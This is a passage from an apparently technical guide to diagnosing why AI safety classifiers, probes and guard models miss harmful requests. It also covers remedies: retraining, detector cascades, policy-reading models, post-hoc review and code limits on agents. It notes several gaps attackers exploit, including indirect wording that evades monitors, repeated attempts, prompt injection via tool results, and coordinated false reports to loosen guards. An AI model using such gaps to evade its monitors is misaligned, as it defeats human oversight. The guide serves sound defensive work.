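The best probe design depended on the kind of typing error. A probe that averaged over the whole message lost only 0.3 points when the errors were near the end of the message. When the researchers misspelled every second word, it lost 16.8 points, compared with 6.9 for the single-token probe. A team should therefore compare designs on every kind of failure it cares about.

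A comparison between designs can mislead if their false positive rates differ. When Fomin prompted Llama 3.1 8B to judge prompts, it caught between 11% and 93% of hidden injections, depending on the wording of the instructions. The wording that caught 93% also flagged 18.9% of the harmless prompts, while the wording that caught 11% flagged 1.4%.

It is also a mistake to compare classifiers at a single training size, because learning curves often cross, as those of classifiers A and B do. In a study that the learning-curve review cites, the curves of logistic regression and decision trees crossed on 15 of 36 datasets. A larger guard model usually differs in more than size because its developers also trained it on a larger amount of general text, so its gain may come from better features. A good comparison changes only one factor, as LongGuard did when it repeated the harmful passage to separate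 the effect of length from that of dilution.

### Train a probe on the features

A team can test whether the features separate the two classes by freezing them and training a simple probe on the failing harmful examples and on harmless ones that resemble them. If the probe does well on new examples, the features contain the distinction and the fault lies in how the classifier uses them. Aziz and colleagues used a similar method to find the shifted scores in low-resource languages.

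A high score needs controls, because a probe can succeed for the wrong reason:

- Shuffle the training labels and train again. On new examples the probe should do no better than chance.
- Train a classifier on word counts alone. If it does as well as the probe, both may rely on wording, as *False Sense of Security* found for malicious prompts.
- Check whether the features reveal which dataset a text came from, and whether the probe depends on that.

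In his version of the last check, Fomin removed from the activations the 16 directions that best identified the source dataset. The probe's accuracy on datasets missing from its training then fell by 1.75 points. As a control, he removed 16 random directions, which changed accuracy by only 0.02 points on average. Some of the directions that identify the dataset evidently also help identify attacks. The effect of removing the dataset directions ranged from a gain of 21 points on one set of attacks to a loss of 34 on another.

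A low score is harder to interpret, because the information may be in the network but at another layer or token. In Fomin's tests on Llama 3.1 8B, a probe at the last token of the user's message caught 43% of the harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark, while a probe four tokens later at the same layer caught 65%. On a set of malicious emails, the earlier probe caught 71% and the later one 29%. A team that had tried only one position could have wrongly concluded that the representation lacked the information, when the problem was the choice of token.

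The text around the message also affects what the features contain. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify it as malicious or benign, and read the probe at the end of the instruction. With the same probe and training examples, the AUC rose by an average of 3.8 points for Llama and 3.2 for Gemma across nine sets of attacks, each left out of training when they tested on it. It rose by only 0.6 for Qwen, whose probe was already close to its maximum.

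For Llama and Gemma, a control instruction to sort messages into classes called A and B, with no further explanation, raised the AUC about as much as the instruction containing words such as "malicious". For Llama, adding an unrelated fact about the ocean had no effect. The gain therefore came from asking the model to classify, not from those words.

### Restore the missing context

Before training anything, a team can use human reviewers to test whether the classifier's input is missing information. It mixes a sample of the failures with harmless examples that resemble them, and asks several reviewers to label each one from exactly the input the classifier receives, with "can't tell" as an option. The team then adds the context it suspects is missing, such as the request, earlier messages or facts about the account, and asks for labels again. Finally, it gives the classifier the same context.

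If reviewers label the examples correctly from only the classifier's input, the failure is not information-limited. If they become accurate only when they also see the context, the failure probably is information-limited. If they still disagree with the full context, the rules are probably unclear, and the team should rewrite them before it collects more labels.

Reviewers can agree and still be wrong, because they may share the same mistaken guess about who is asking, so the sample should consist of cases where the team knows the truth from another source, such as an investigation of the account. People are also an imperfect benchmark because they may overlook patterns that a classifier can find in long or technical text.

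In Gupta and colleagues' work on tables, a model did worse than human readers who saw the same input. On two test sets, the readers' majority verdict matched the reference label for about 84% of the statements, while the model reached 74.9% on one and 65.6% on the other. At least 9 points of the model's error on the first set and 18 on the second were therefore not due to missing information.

Their model also made poor use of the context it did have. A version that saw the statement without the table was still right 60.5% of the time on the first of these sets. When annotators edited the tables so that the right answer changed, the full model's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 44.0%. After adding context to a safety classifier, a team should run the same kind of check by altering the context so that the right label changes and seeing whether the verdict changes too.

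Some guards cannot receive the context. Two of the guards in Fomin's comparison, PromptGuard 2 and LlamaGuard, cannot take in descriptions of the tools an AI agent can use, so he could not test them on attacks hidden in tool results. A guard that accepts the right input can still miss most attacks. Llama 3.1 8B, used as a judge, could take these conversations but caught 21.5% of the attacks. A probe that had never trained on that dataset caught 99.2%, with a slightly higher false positive rate.

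### Hold out a whole family of failures

Adding examples of a failure to the training data may fix the cases a team has without fixing the weakness behind them. To find out, the team can leave one whole type of the failure out of the added data, then test the retrained classifier on that type.

In *Diversify Your Datasets* (2019), Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues applied this to numerical reasoning with BERT, a newer model than ESIM. After 10,000 examples the model seemed to have learned to compare numbers, so Liu's test alone would have suggested a gap in the training data. They then trained it only on numbers from 30 to 49. It did well on new sentences with numbers in that range, but stayed below 70% on numbers from 60 to 79 and from 200 to 299, even after 20,000 examples. They suspect that it had mostly memorized pairs of numbers.

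The result depends on which examples are held out of training. Rozen and colleagues also taught the model that "I baked him a cake" implies "I baked a cake for him". It handled verbs that were missing from its training about as well as familiar ones, but when it had trained only on simple sentences, it did much worse on complicated ones.

Holding out a single dataset may be too easy a test of a safety classifier. Fomin trained a probe with one of two collections of openly harmful requests left out at a time, and it caught an average of 71.1% of the requests in the missing collection. When he left out both, it caught 44.6%. The collection that stayed in the training data had partly made up for the missing one.

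Averages over families can hide that a repair made results worse on some of them. David and Fomin tried an instruction that only told the model to read the message carefully. Llama's average AUC hardly changed, but its AUC rose on two benchmarks and fell from 83 to 63 on attempts to extract a password.

### An order for the tests

The tests differ greatly in cost, and an early result can make later ones unnecessary. A reasonable order is:

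1. Correct any wrong labels among the failures, then have people label a sample with and without extra context.
2. Check whether the classifier ranks the failing examples above harmless ones. If it does, a new threshold may be enough.
3. Put one family of the failure aside. Train on several doses drawn from the other families, and score each version on new examples, the reserved family and the original test set.
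4. If much of the failure remains, repeat the largest dose with other training settings and fit a curve through the doses.
5. Train other designs on the same examples.
6. Train probes on the features at several layers and tokens, with controls.

| Result | Likely kind | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A dose fixes new examples and the reserved family, and the original score holds | Data-limited | An artefact that all the families share |
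| A dose fixes new examples but not the reserved family | Data-limited, with too little variety in the dose | A design that can only memorize the failure |
| A dose fixes the failure but lowers the original score | Conflicting labels or rules | Too few harmless examples in the dose, or poor training settings |
| Doses do little, and another design with the same data does much better | Design-limited | Poor tuning of the first design, or different false positive rates |
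| Doses and new designs do little, and probes cannot separate examples that people label correctly | Representation-limited | Probes at the wrong layer or token, or with too few examples |
| People label correctly only with added context | Information-limited | Context that gives away the label by accident |

### Why one failed attempt proves little

A successful repair shows that the classifier could learn the task, but a failed one shows only that a particular amount of training, with particular settings, did not work. Gupta and colleagues tried three learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the model. The model did not converge with two of them, so a researcher who had tried only one of those two would have seen a failure unrelated to the model's ability. Similarly, the attention probe in Google's tests would have seemed unable to find short attacks in long texts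 if the team had never trained it on long texts.

Several failed attempts are better evidence than one, especially if they are of different kinds, but they can still mislead. Fomin tried seven standard methods for helping a probe on unfamiliar datasets, and none changed its accuracy there by more than about two points. He and David later tested another method, the instruction to classify, and it raised the AUC on unfamiliar datasets. Some of those datasets were also in the first study, although the two studies measured performance differently. A team that says a failure "cannot" be fixed should therefore list what it tried, how much of each remedy it used and how much tuning each attempt received.

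### A worked case with invented numbers

Suppose the guard model for a company's writing assistant misses 60% of requests for emails that impersonate another organization. All the numbers in this case are invented. The guard's threshold is set so that it flags 4% of similar but harmless requests, which come from people who really do write for a bank, a courier or a tax office. On its original test set, the guard misses 5% of harmful requests.

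The team first gives reviewers 100 of the missed requests, mixed with 100 harmless ones. From the text alone, the reviewers correctly label 64 of the missed requests as harmful and answer "can't tell" for the other 36. When they see who owns the account, they settle 31 of those 36. The guard misses 60% of harmful requests, and reviewers can't settle about 36% of those misses from the text, so roughly 22 of the 60 percentage points are information-limited. With a sample of 100, the true figure could be between 16 and 27 points.

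The team then trains the guard on requests about banks, couriers and tax offices, half of them harmless, and holds out fake payroll emails for testing. After each batch of training data, the team resets the threshold to keep the false positive rate at 4%.

| Version | Familiar families missed | Payroll emails missed | Original test set missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dose | 60% | 60% | 5% |
| 100 examples | 52% | 58% | 5% |
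| 400 examples | 44% | 54% | 5% |
| 1,600 examples | 40% | 51% | 5% |
| 1,600 examples, best of three learning rates | 34% | 45% | 5% |
| 1,600 examples, larger guard, best of three learning rates | 33% | 44% | 5% |

The miss rate on familiar families falls by 8 points and then by 4 as the dose quadruples, so the formula gives a floor of 36%. But the team tested on 400 harmful requests, so each miss rate has a standard error of about 2.5 points. If the middle miss rate were 42% instead of 44%, the floor would be 39.5%. If it were 46%, the two falls would be equal, and the formula would give no floor.

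Changing the learning rate then lowers the miss rate to 34%, below the estimated floor of 36%, which applied only to the original training settings. The larger guard lowers it by one more point, which is well within the noise.

About 12 points of the guard's 34% miss rate remain after subtracting the 22 points that need account information. A probe trained on the guard's features with the same 1,600 examples misses 35%, a probe at another layer misses 36%, and a classifier that counts words misses 55%. These results could mean that the features don't separate the remaining requests, or that 1,600 examples are too few for both the guard and the probes.

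The team labels another 4,800 requests, for a total of 6,400, and the miss rate falls to 31%. Data and better settings have removed 29 of the original 60 points, and the fall on payroll emails shows that much of the improvement carries over to a new family. About 22 of the remaining 31 points, and possibly as many as 27, are misses that the guard can't catch without information about the sender. That leaves between 4 and 9 points that could come from the design or the features. Having more reviewers label another few hundred missed requests would narrow that range, and would probably cost less than building a new guard.

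## What to build when retraining is not the answer

In the impersonation example, the writing assistant's guard still missed 31% of harmful requests after the team had labelled 6,400 examples. Most of those misses depended on who owned the account, which the guard cannot learn from more examples. The team can instead build something around the guard, such as a second detector, a model that applies written rules, a review after the answer has gone out, or ordinary code that limits what the assistant can do. Each of these adds computation, delay or staff work, and each can fail in its own way.

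Some failures need only a repair to the classifier itself. If the classifier misses a harmful passage because it sits in a long text, a team should first try chunking the text or using a rolling window, which usually takes less work than building a new component.

### Two detectors and the misses they share

Suppose a guard misses 10% of harmful requests. The team adds a second detector that also misses 10%, and the system blocks any request that either one flags. A harmful request now gets through only if both miss it:

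share missed by both = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of harmful requests, and a request gets through only if both miss it. If their errors are independent, the pair misses 10% × 10% = 1%. If the second detector misses half of what the first misses, the pair misses 5%. If it misses exactly the same requests, the pair misses 10% and the second detector adds nothing. The second detector's own miss rate is 10% in all three cases, so that rate is a poor measure of how much it adds. To measure that, the team has to run it on the requests the first one missed.

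If two detectors each flag 1% of harmless requests independently, together they flag 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. A fair comparison with a single detector therefore requires raising both thresholds to keep the total false alarm rate at about 1%. Suppose one detector misses 10% of harmful requests at a 1% false alarm rate, and each detector misses 14% at 0.5%. If the second detector misses half of what the first misses, the pair misses 7%, which is better than using one detector. If it misses 80% of them, the pair misses 11.2%, which is worse.

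Real detectors miss many of the same requests. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested four guard models, two activation probes and Latent Guard, which compares a request's activations with the averages for known harmful and harmless requests. Each flagged 1% of ordinary conversations. The test set included 344 harmful requests that Google's Gemma 4 31B refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded less directly. The best single monitor missed 153 of them.

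If the two best monitors had made independent errors, both would have missed about 79 requests. The best real pair missed 108, at a false positive rate of 1.8%. At the same false positive rate, the best single monitor missed 116, so adding a second monitor stopped only eight more requests. When Karne limited each pair to a total false positive rate of 1%, no pair that blocked a request when either monitor flagged it beat the best single monitor. Averaging the two monitors' scores beat it for one of the 21 pairs. All seven monitors together, also limited to 1%, missed 184.

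According to Karne, the overlap arises because the monitors and the model they protect both treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. When requests were worded most indirectly, Qwen3Guard caught 55% of those that Gemma refused and 26% of those that Gemma answered. Because the model's own refusals are also a layer of defense, a new detector is worth adding only if it catches requests that get past both the model and the existing guard.

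Cunningham and colleagues had more success combining classifiers. Averaging the scores of a probe and a guard model worked better than using either alone, and the improvement was much larger than from combining two guard models. Equal weights worked about as well as any. The researchers chose the weights on the same attacks they reported results for, so all the combinations look slightly better than they would on new attacks.

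The two studies differ in training data and input, which may explain the results. Anthropic's probe and guard were both trained on large amounts of data about one subject, weapons, and both read the model's answer as well as the request. Karne's monitors read only the request, and the probes were trained on 3,000 general examples. An answer often states openly what an indirect request only implies, so detectors that read it have more information on which their results can differ.

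Combining detectors also cannot do better than the trade-off curve that Ray derived for the information they share. A probe and a guard model that read the same conversation can compensate for flaws in each other's design and features, but neither can supply a fact about the sender that the conversation doesn't contain.

Average miss rates also understate the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63%. At a 10% miss rate, the attacker reaches about the same chance after ten attempts. A good second detector therefore slows attacks down and makes them easier to notice if someone is watching for repeated attempts.

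### Running the expensive detector on a fraction of traffic

In a cascade, a classifier that uses little compute checks all traffic and passes only part of it to a second classifier that uses more. The first classifier can raise many false alarms, because a false alarm at this stage uses some extra compute but does not block the user.

Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade from two guard models. The smaller cost about a third as much to run as the larger and passed on about 10% of traffic. If running the larger guard on everything costs 1, the cascade costs 0.33 for the small guard and 0.10 for the large one. The small guard therefore accounted for about 77% of the bill, and replacing it with a probe would remove most of the remaining cost. Their final system works this way:

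1. A probe scores every exchange while the protected model writes its answer.
2. When the probe's score crosses a threshold, the system passes the exchange to a guard model trained from Claude Haiku 4.5. This happened with about 5.5% of traffic.
3. The system multiplies the probe's score by 0.55 and the guard's by 0.45, adds them, and blocks the answer if the sum is too high.

Anthropic ran the system on a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025, in a "shadow" deployment that recorded what the system would have blocked. The table compares the system with Anthropic's earlier designs.

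| System | Added computation (older pair = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of input and output classifiers | 100 | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two guard models | 27.8 | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Cascade of probe and guard model | 3.5 | 0.51 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and credible. Anthropic puts the added computation at about 1% for a model like Claude Opus 4, against 23.7% for the first system. It also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% reported in the first paper. But the older pair of classifiers that the researchers rebuilt for this comparison had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and two of the intermediate designs refused less than the final one. Most of the 87% drop therefore came from other changes, and the final design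 mainly reduced the computation needed for protection.

The evidence on attacks is thinner. Red-teamers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts and 1,700 hours of work. At the older pair's rate they would have found three or four, but if the two systems were equally strong, the new one would still have had a count this low about one time in seven by chance. A low count from human red-teamers may also understate what a determined attacker with good tools could find. Anthropic reported in autumn 2026 that its automated red-teaming system had matched or beaten the best human attack in all 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of its biological weapons classifiers. The automated system took 24 to 48 hours, while the human bug bounties had run for weeks or months.

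The second stage of a cascade can't catch harmful exchanges that the first stage misses, because it only checks what the first stage escalates. Suppose the probe misses 2% of harmful exchanges at its low threshold, and the combined score misses 5% of the harmful exchanges that the probe escalates. The system then misses 2% + 0.98 × 5%, or 6.9%, and no improvement to the guard can bring that below 2%. An attacker only needs to get past the probe. A team can monitor for these misses by running the guard on a small random sample of the traffic that the probe did not escalate.

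In Google's version, Kramár and colleagues gave the probe two thresholds. It passes requests that score below the lower one, flags those above the upper one, and defers the rest to a larger language model. Deferring 8% of the time to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars are wide. A setting that cost about one fiftieth as much as running Flash on every request also had a lower error than Flash alone. Because the probe's own cost is negligible, that setting probably deferred only about 2% of requests.

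Deferring to a larger model helps when the probe's score reflects its uncertainty reasonably well. If the probe is confidently wrong, the larger model never sees the request. Attackers who adapt to a defense look for such inputs, and the researchers acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

### Models that read the rules

Sometimes the features and design are adequate, but the classifier learned rules that have since changed. A policy layer can help because the team can update the rules by editing a document, without new labels. The model that applies the document must be able to follow rules it was not trained on.

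OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes two openly available models that judge text against a written policy. The operator supplies the policy along with the text and can choose how much reasoning the model does. The model writes out its reasoning and then a label. The operator can change the policy without retraining the model, and the change applies from the next text.

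OpenAI tested the models on several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the labels under every policy were right. The larger model scored 46.3%, the smaller 43.6%, and the general model they were built from about 32%. GPT-5, a far larger system, scored 43.2%. These scores understate accuracy on individual policies. If there were ten policies and errors were independent, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each would get all ten right 46% of the time. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, so the accuracy on a single policy is unknown.

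The report describes two weaknesses of models that reason directly from the policy. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform them, so OpenAI suggests a dedicated classifier for more complex risks. The reasoning also takes time and computation. For Safety Reasoner, its own similar model, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content to check, and sometimes sends the user the answer before the check finishes.

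A model that reasons from a policy seems to depend less on wording than trained guards do, but it can miss more of the blunt requests. In Karne's measurements, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model caught 59% of the most indirect harmful requests, more than any of the three trained guards at the same false positive rate. But it caught only 76% of the bluntest ones, while the trained guards caught between 94% and 99%.

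### Teaching a small model to follow a document

A small model can usually read a policy, but it may ignore the details and rely on a general idea of what is offensive. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a 9-billion-parameter model in a way that penalizes this. The two lead authors work at Zentropi, which released the model, and the other four are at Stanford University.

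Each of their training examples consists of a policy, a text and a label, and the same text appears with opposite labels under different policies. For example, the earlier sentence "Calling them vermin is vile", with "vermin" again standing in for a slur, breaks a policy that bans every appearance of the slur but not one that bans only its use against people. A model that ignores the policy gives the same answer both times and is wrong once, so a model can do well only by reading the policy.

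This works only if each policy gives one clear answer. The researchers used a procedure they call binocular labeling to find unclear wording:

1. They wrote a policy and had a language model rephrase it without changing its meaning.
2. An automated labelling tool labelled the same texts under both wordings.
3. People reviewed only the texts where the two labels differed.
4. The researchers rewrote the policy to remove the ambiguity and repeated the process until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 above 0.9.

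They then made stricter and looser versions of each policy, about 15 to 25 for some subjects. The finished model reads a policy and a text and answers yes or no. The table shows F1 scores out of 100 for CoPE, for GPT-4o with the same policies, and for two guard models with fixed categories.

| Test | CoPE | GPT-4o | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, researchers' own test | 91 | 87 | 74 | 80 |
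| Hate speech, public Ethos test | 84 | 84 | 83 | 82 |
| Toxic speech | 90 | 75 | n/a | n/a |
| Sexual content | 89 | 82 | 60 | 85 |
| Self-harm | 88 | 88 | 73 | 78 |
| Harassment | 73 | 30 | n/a | 52 |

Matching GPT-4o is a good result for a model of this size, and the test policies and texts were not in its training data. But the same procedure produced the training labels and the labels in most of these tests, so CoPE may have an advantage from having learned how its makers interpret a rule. On Ethos, which other researchers built, the four models score within two points of one another.

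Chakrabarti and colleagues left out rules that depend on whether a claim is true or what its author intends, because two careful readers would not reach the same answer from the text. A policy layer of this kind therefore cannot settle information-limited failures. The researchers tested only English, and they cannot tell whether the weak result on harassment is due to poor data or a harder subject. CoPE may also be too slow for real-time filtering. It answers in under 200 milliseconds on a data-center chip, but the researchers put the limit at 100.

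### Turning user reports into rules

Other rules are not in any document. A hospital, a law firm and a school may each have a different view of whether an AI agent should forward a colleague's schedule, and nobody writes all these norms down in advance. In Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *LiSA*, researchers at Google and Seoul National University tried to recover such norms from the occasional complaints of users. The guard model itself never changes:

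1. The guard allows or refuses each request, and the system records the mistakes that users report.
2. At the end of the day, a stronger language model turns the reports into general rules, each with a verdict. One such rule holds that sharing public information is fine even for people in confidential jobs.
3. Where similar cases received opposite labels, the system adds narrower rules for each side. Sharing between coworkers might be fine for routine planning but wrong for a client's insurance details.
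4. For each new request, the system finds the few stored rules closest in meaning and adds them to the guard's prompt.

A rule based on one complaint could do a lot of damage, so a general rule has to earn its place. The system counts how often later evidence has confirmed or contradicted it and calculates a cautious estimate of its accuracy, one that the true accuracy exceeds with 95% probability. For a rule with s confirmations and no contradictions, starting from no prior opinion, that estimate is:

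0.05^(1/(s + 1))

A rule scores 22% with one confirmation, just under 55% with four, and 61% with five. The default threshold is 55%, so a general rule needs about five confirmations with no contradictions before it reaches the guard, or about seven with one contradiction.

In simulations with three public test sets on privacy and harmful agent tasks, the average F1 rose from 0.818 for the unchanged guard to 0.962. When the researchers reversed 20% of the reported labels at random, F1 was 0.917 with the evidence threshold and 0.854 with the same stored rules but no threshold. With clean labels, F1 fell to 0.931 without the narrow rules and to 0.959 without the evidence threshold.

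The simulation was easier than real use would be, because the method learned of every mistake the guard made that day, whereas real users report few. More importantly, real reports would be skewed, because users whose honest requests are refused have a reason to complain and attackers whose harmful requests get through do not. Rules built from such reports would gradually allow more. The random label errors in the test are also weak evidence of how the method would handle coordinated false reports meant to loosen the guard. Kim and colleagues describe the experiments as a controlled substitute for deployment and recommend setting the threshold for each use.

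LiSA therefore suits failures where the missing information is a local norm and a wrong decision is tolerable for a day. It adds a search and a longer prompt to each request, but in the researchers' comparison it offered a better trade-off between score and added delay than switching to a larger guard.

### Review after the answer

A check that runs after the answer cannot prevent the first harm, but it can use more time and reveal patterns. Since June 2026 Anthropic has run such a check, called self-assessment, on much of Claude's traffic. BusinessToday's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that after answering, the model writes a short note that the user does not see, giving the type of potential harm, its priority and whether the model refused. Anthropic uses these notes to choose conversations for review and leaves blocking to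 the real-time safeguards.

Self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flags 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a reported false positive rate of 1%. The check uses about ten extra tokens and adds less than 2% to computing costs, according to a Hindi-language article on the Indian news site ABP Live.

The 78% is agreement with another classifier, which also misses some harmful conversations. If the expensive classifier catches 90% of truly harmful conversations, self-assessment catches between 70% and 80% of them, depending on how many of the other 10% it finds. The overlap problem applies here too, because the same model answers the request and judges it. The model can also see its answer when judging, which may help where the request alone looked innocent.

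A 1% false positive rate is also high for rare events. Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations are harmful. The check flags 780 of them and 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 7% of its flags are correct. Reviewing all the flags at two minutes each would take about 360 hours, so the priority levels matter because they let reviewers start with the cases most likely to be serious.

Review after the fact is a poor substitute for blocking. ABP Live reports that attackers succeeded in 54% of cases in an internal cybersecurity test where self-assessment was the only safeguard. Review is good at catching harm that no single conversation reveals. In August the review system flagged more than 100,000 cases of material related to child abuse from one customer, and Anthropic reported them to the authorities. A company can close an account on such evidence even if each request alone would have been borderline.

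### Limits that no model has to judge

The remedies so far all depend on some model's judgment. For an AI agent that acts through tools, a company can also write limits into ordinary code that checks each action before it happens. Ray uses the example of an assistant that sends emails and transfers money, with these rules:

- No emails with personal data to anyone outside an approved list.
- No more than a fixed total per recipient per day.
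- No messages after the user has withdrawn permission.

Code can enforce the spending limit exactly. It keeps a running total for each recipient and day, and allows a transfer only if the total plus the new amount stays within the limit. A prompt injection can cause the model to attempt a transfer of any size, but its wording doesn't affect this check. To enforce the ban on messages after a withdrawal, code only needs to store whether a withdrawal has occurred. The email rule is harder because code can check the recipient against a list but cannot reliably tell whether a text contains personal data.

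Code can check actions against a record because actions have fields with definite values, such as a recipient, an amount and a time. The meaning of a text has no such fields, so a program that searches for a slur flags people who quote it in protest and misses insults that don't use it.

Developers can sometimes replace a judgment about meaning with a stricter rule based on fact. For example, the assistant could ask for approval before sending any email to an unlisted address, whatever the email contains. Suppose it sends 100 emails a day, ten of them to unlisted addresses, and one of those ten contains personal data. The rule stops the leak if the reviewer notices it, but it also interrupts the reviewer nine times needlessly. Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on how harmful one leak would be and how carefully the reviewer still reads the tenth request of the day. Ray's guarantees cover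 human approval only if the approver never lets a violation through.

Code also fails by permitting harm that stays within its limits. With a daily limit of $500 per recipient, an attacker who controls 20 accounts can collect $10,000 in a day, so the system also needs an overall limit. The agent must not be able to change the clock that defines a day. The check covers only requests that pass through it, so an agent that can reach the bank's service another way can avoid it.

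Some developers go further and redesign the agent. Ray contrasts CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, with Constitutional Classifiers. CaMeL makes attacks harder by changing the architecture around the model, while the classifiers strengthen the judge. Any such restriction can reduce what the agent gets done, so a team should compare the agent's results on the same tasks with and without it.

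In the impersonation example, a rule in code could block requests to write as a bank from any account that does not belong to one. The rule would still need a classifier to recognize when a requested email is in a bank's name. That is much easier than judging whether the sender is honest, and reviewers could probably do it from the text in nearly every case.

### The case against adding layers

Many engineers would still rather retrain. Every layer needs its own test set, thresholds and maintenance, and adds delay unless it can run alongside the others. A probe reads one model's activations, so a team has to recheck it, and perhaps retrain it, whenever that model changes. False alarms also add up. If five layers each independently flag 0.5% of harmless requests, together they flag about 2.5%, and a user who complains may find that no team is responsible for the total.

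Karne's work is the best evidence for retraining because it tests both retraining and stacking monitors on the same failure. Stacking monitors barely helped. Of the harmful requests that the model answers, one guard, Qwen3Guard, caught 24% before retraining and 89% after. The training data included each harmful request in several wordings, from indirect to blunt, all labelled harmful, along with harmless requests that varied in the same way. The guard also improved on public test sets it had not seen.

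The results depended heavily on the choice of data. Without the varied wordings, similar training reached only 42%. With them but without the harmless counterparts, the guard reached 98% but raised more false alarms. When Karne tried to correct those by adding harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake, taken from a public collection, the gains on unseen test sets disappeared because the guard learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of safety. A team that tried only this version might have concluded that it needed a second detector.

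Complexity can also hide a layer that is not working. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate and chat with its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so the records that might have exposed the gap were missing. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of them lacked screening that could stop even low-skilled attackers.

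The incident shows that a layer's test results apply only while the layer is running. One incident cannot show that layered systems fail more often than simple ones, and someone could switch off a single classifier the same way. A simple safeguard is to regularly send each layer a known harmful test request through every route that real traffic takes, and to raise an alarm if the layer does not flag it.

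Layers also vary too much in the computation they require for one rule to cover them all. The extra computation is easy to justify for a probe that adds about 1% and escalates 5.5% of traffic, but harder for a reasoning model that reads a long policy for every message. Retraining should usually come first when a few suitable examples lower the miss rate, since Sangfor's full retraining cycle took a day and about two hours of a person's time. A new layer makes sense when it reads something the classifier cannot, or when tests show that it catches a good share of the current misses without raising total false alarms. The team should remove a layer that does neither.

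### Remedies by kind of failure

| Kind of failure | First remedy | Risk that remains | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-limited | Retrain on varied examples of the failure and similar harmless ones | New attacks, until someone notices them | Miss rate on a family left out of training, at a fixed false positive rate |
| Design-limited | Change how the classifier combines what it reads, then consider a separate detector for the affected inputs | More false alarms, especially on long texts | Both error rates, broken down by length or format |
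| Representation-limited | Add a detector with different features, in a cascade if it is expensive | Requests that both detectors miss or the first stage never passes on | Share of the first detector's misses that the second catches, and total false alarms |
| Information-limited, where the missing fact concerns the sender or setting | Supply the fact, through the full exchange, trusted access or rules learned from local reports | Stolen accounts, false reports and honest users who cannot prove who they are | Harm among approved users, and legitimate users still blocked |
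| Information-limited, where the system can act | Limit tools and amounts in code, and ask a person to approve the rest | Harm within the limits, and careless approvals | Tasks completed and attacks stopped, with and without the limits |
| Unclear or changing labels | Rewrite the policy, then retrain or use a model that reads it | Ambiguous clauses and rules that depend on intent | How often people who apply the policy separately agree |
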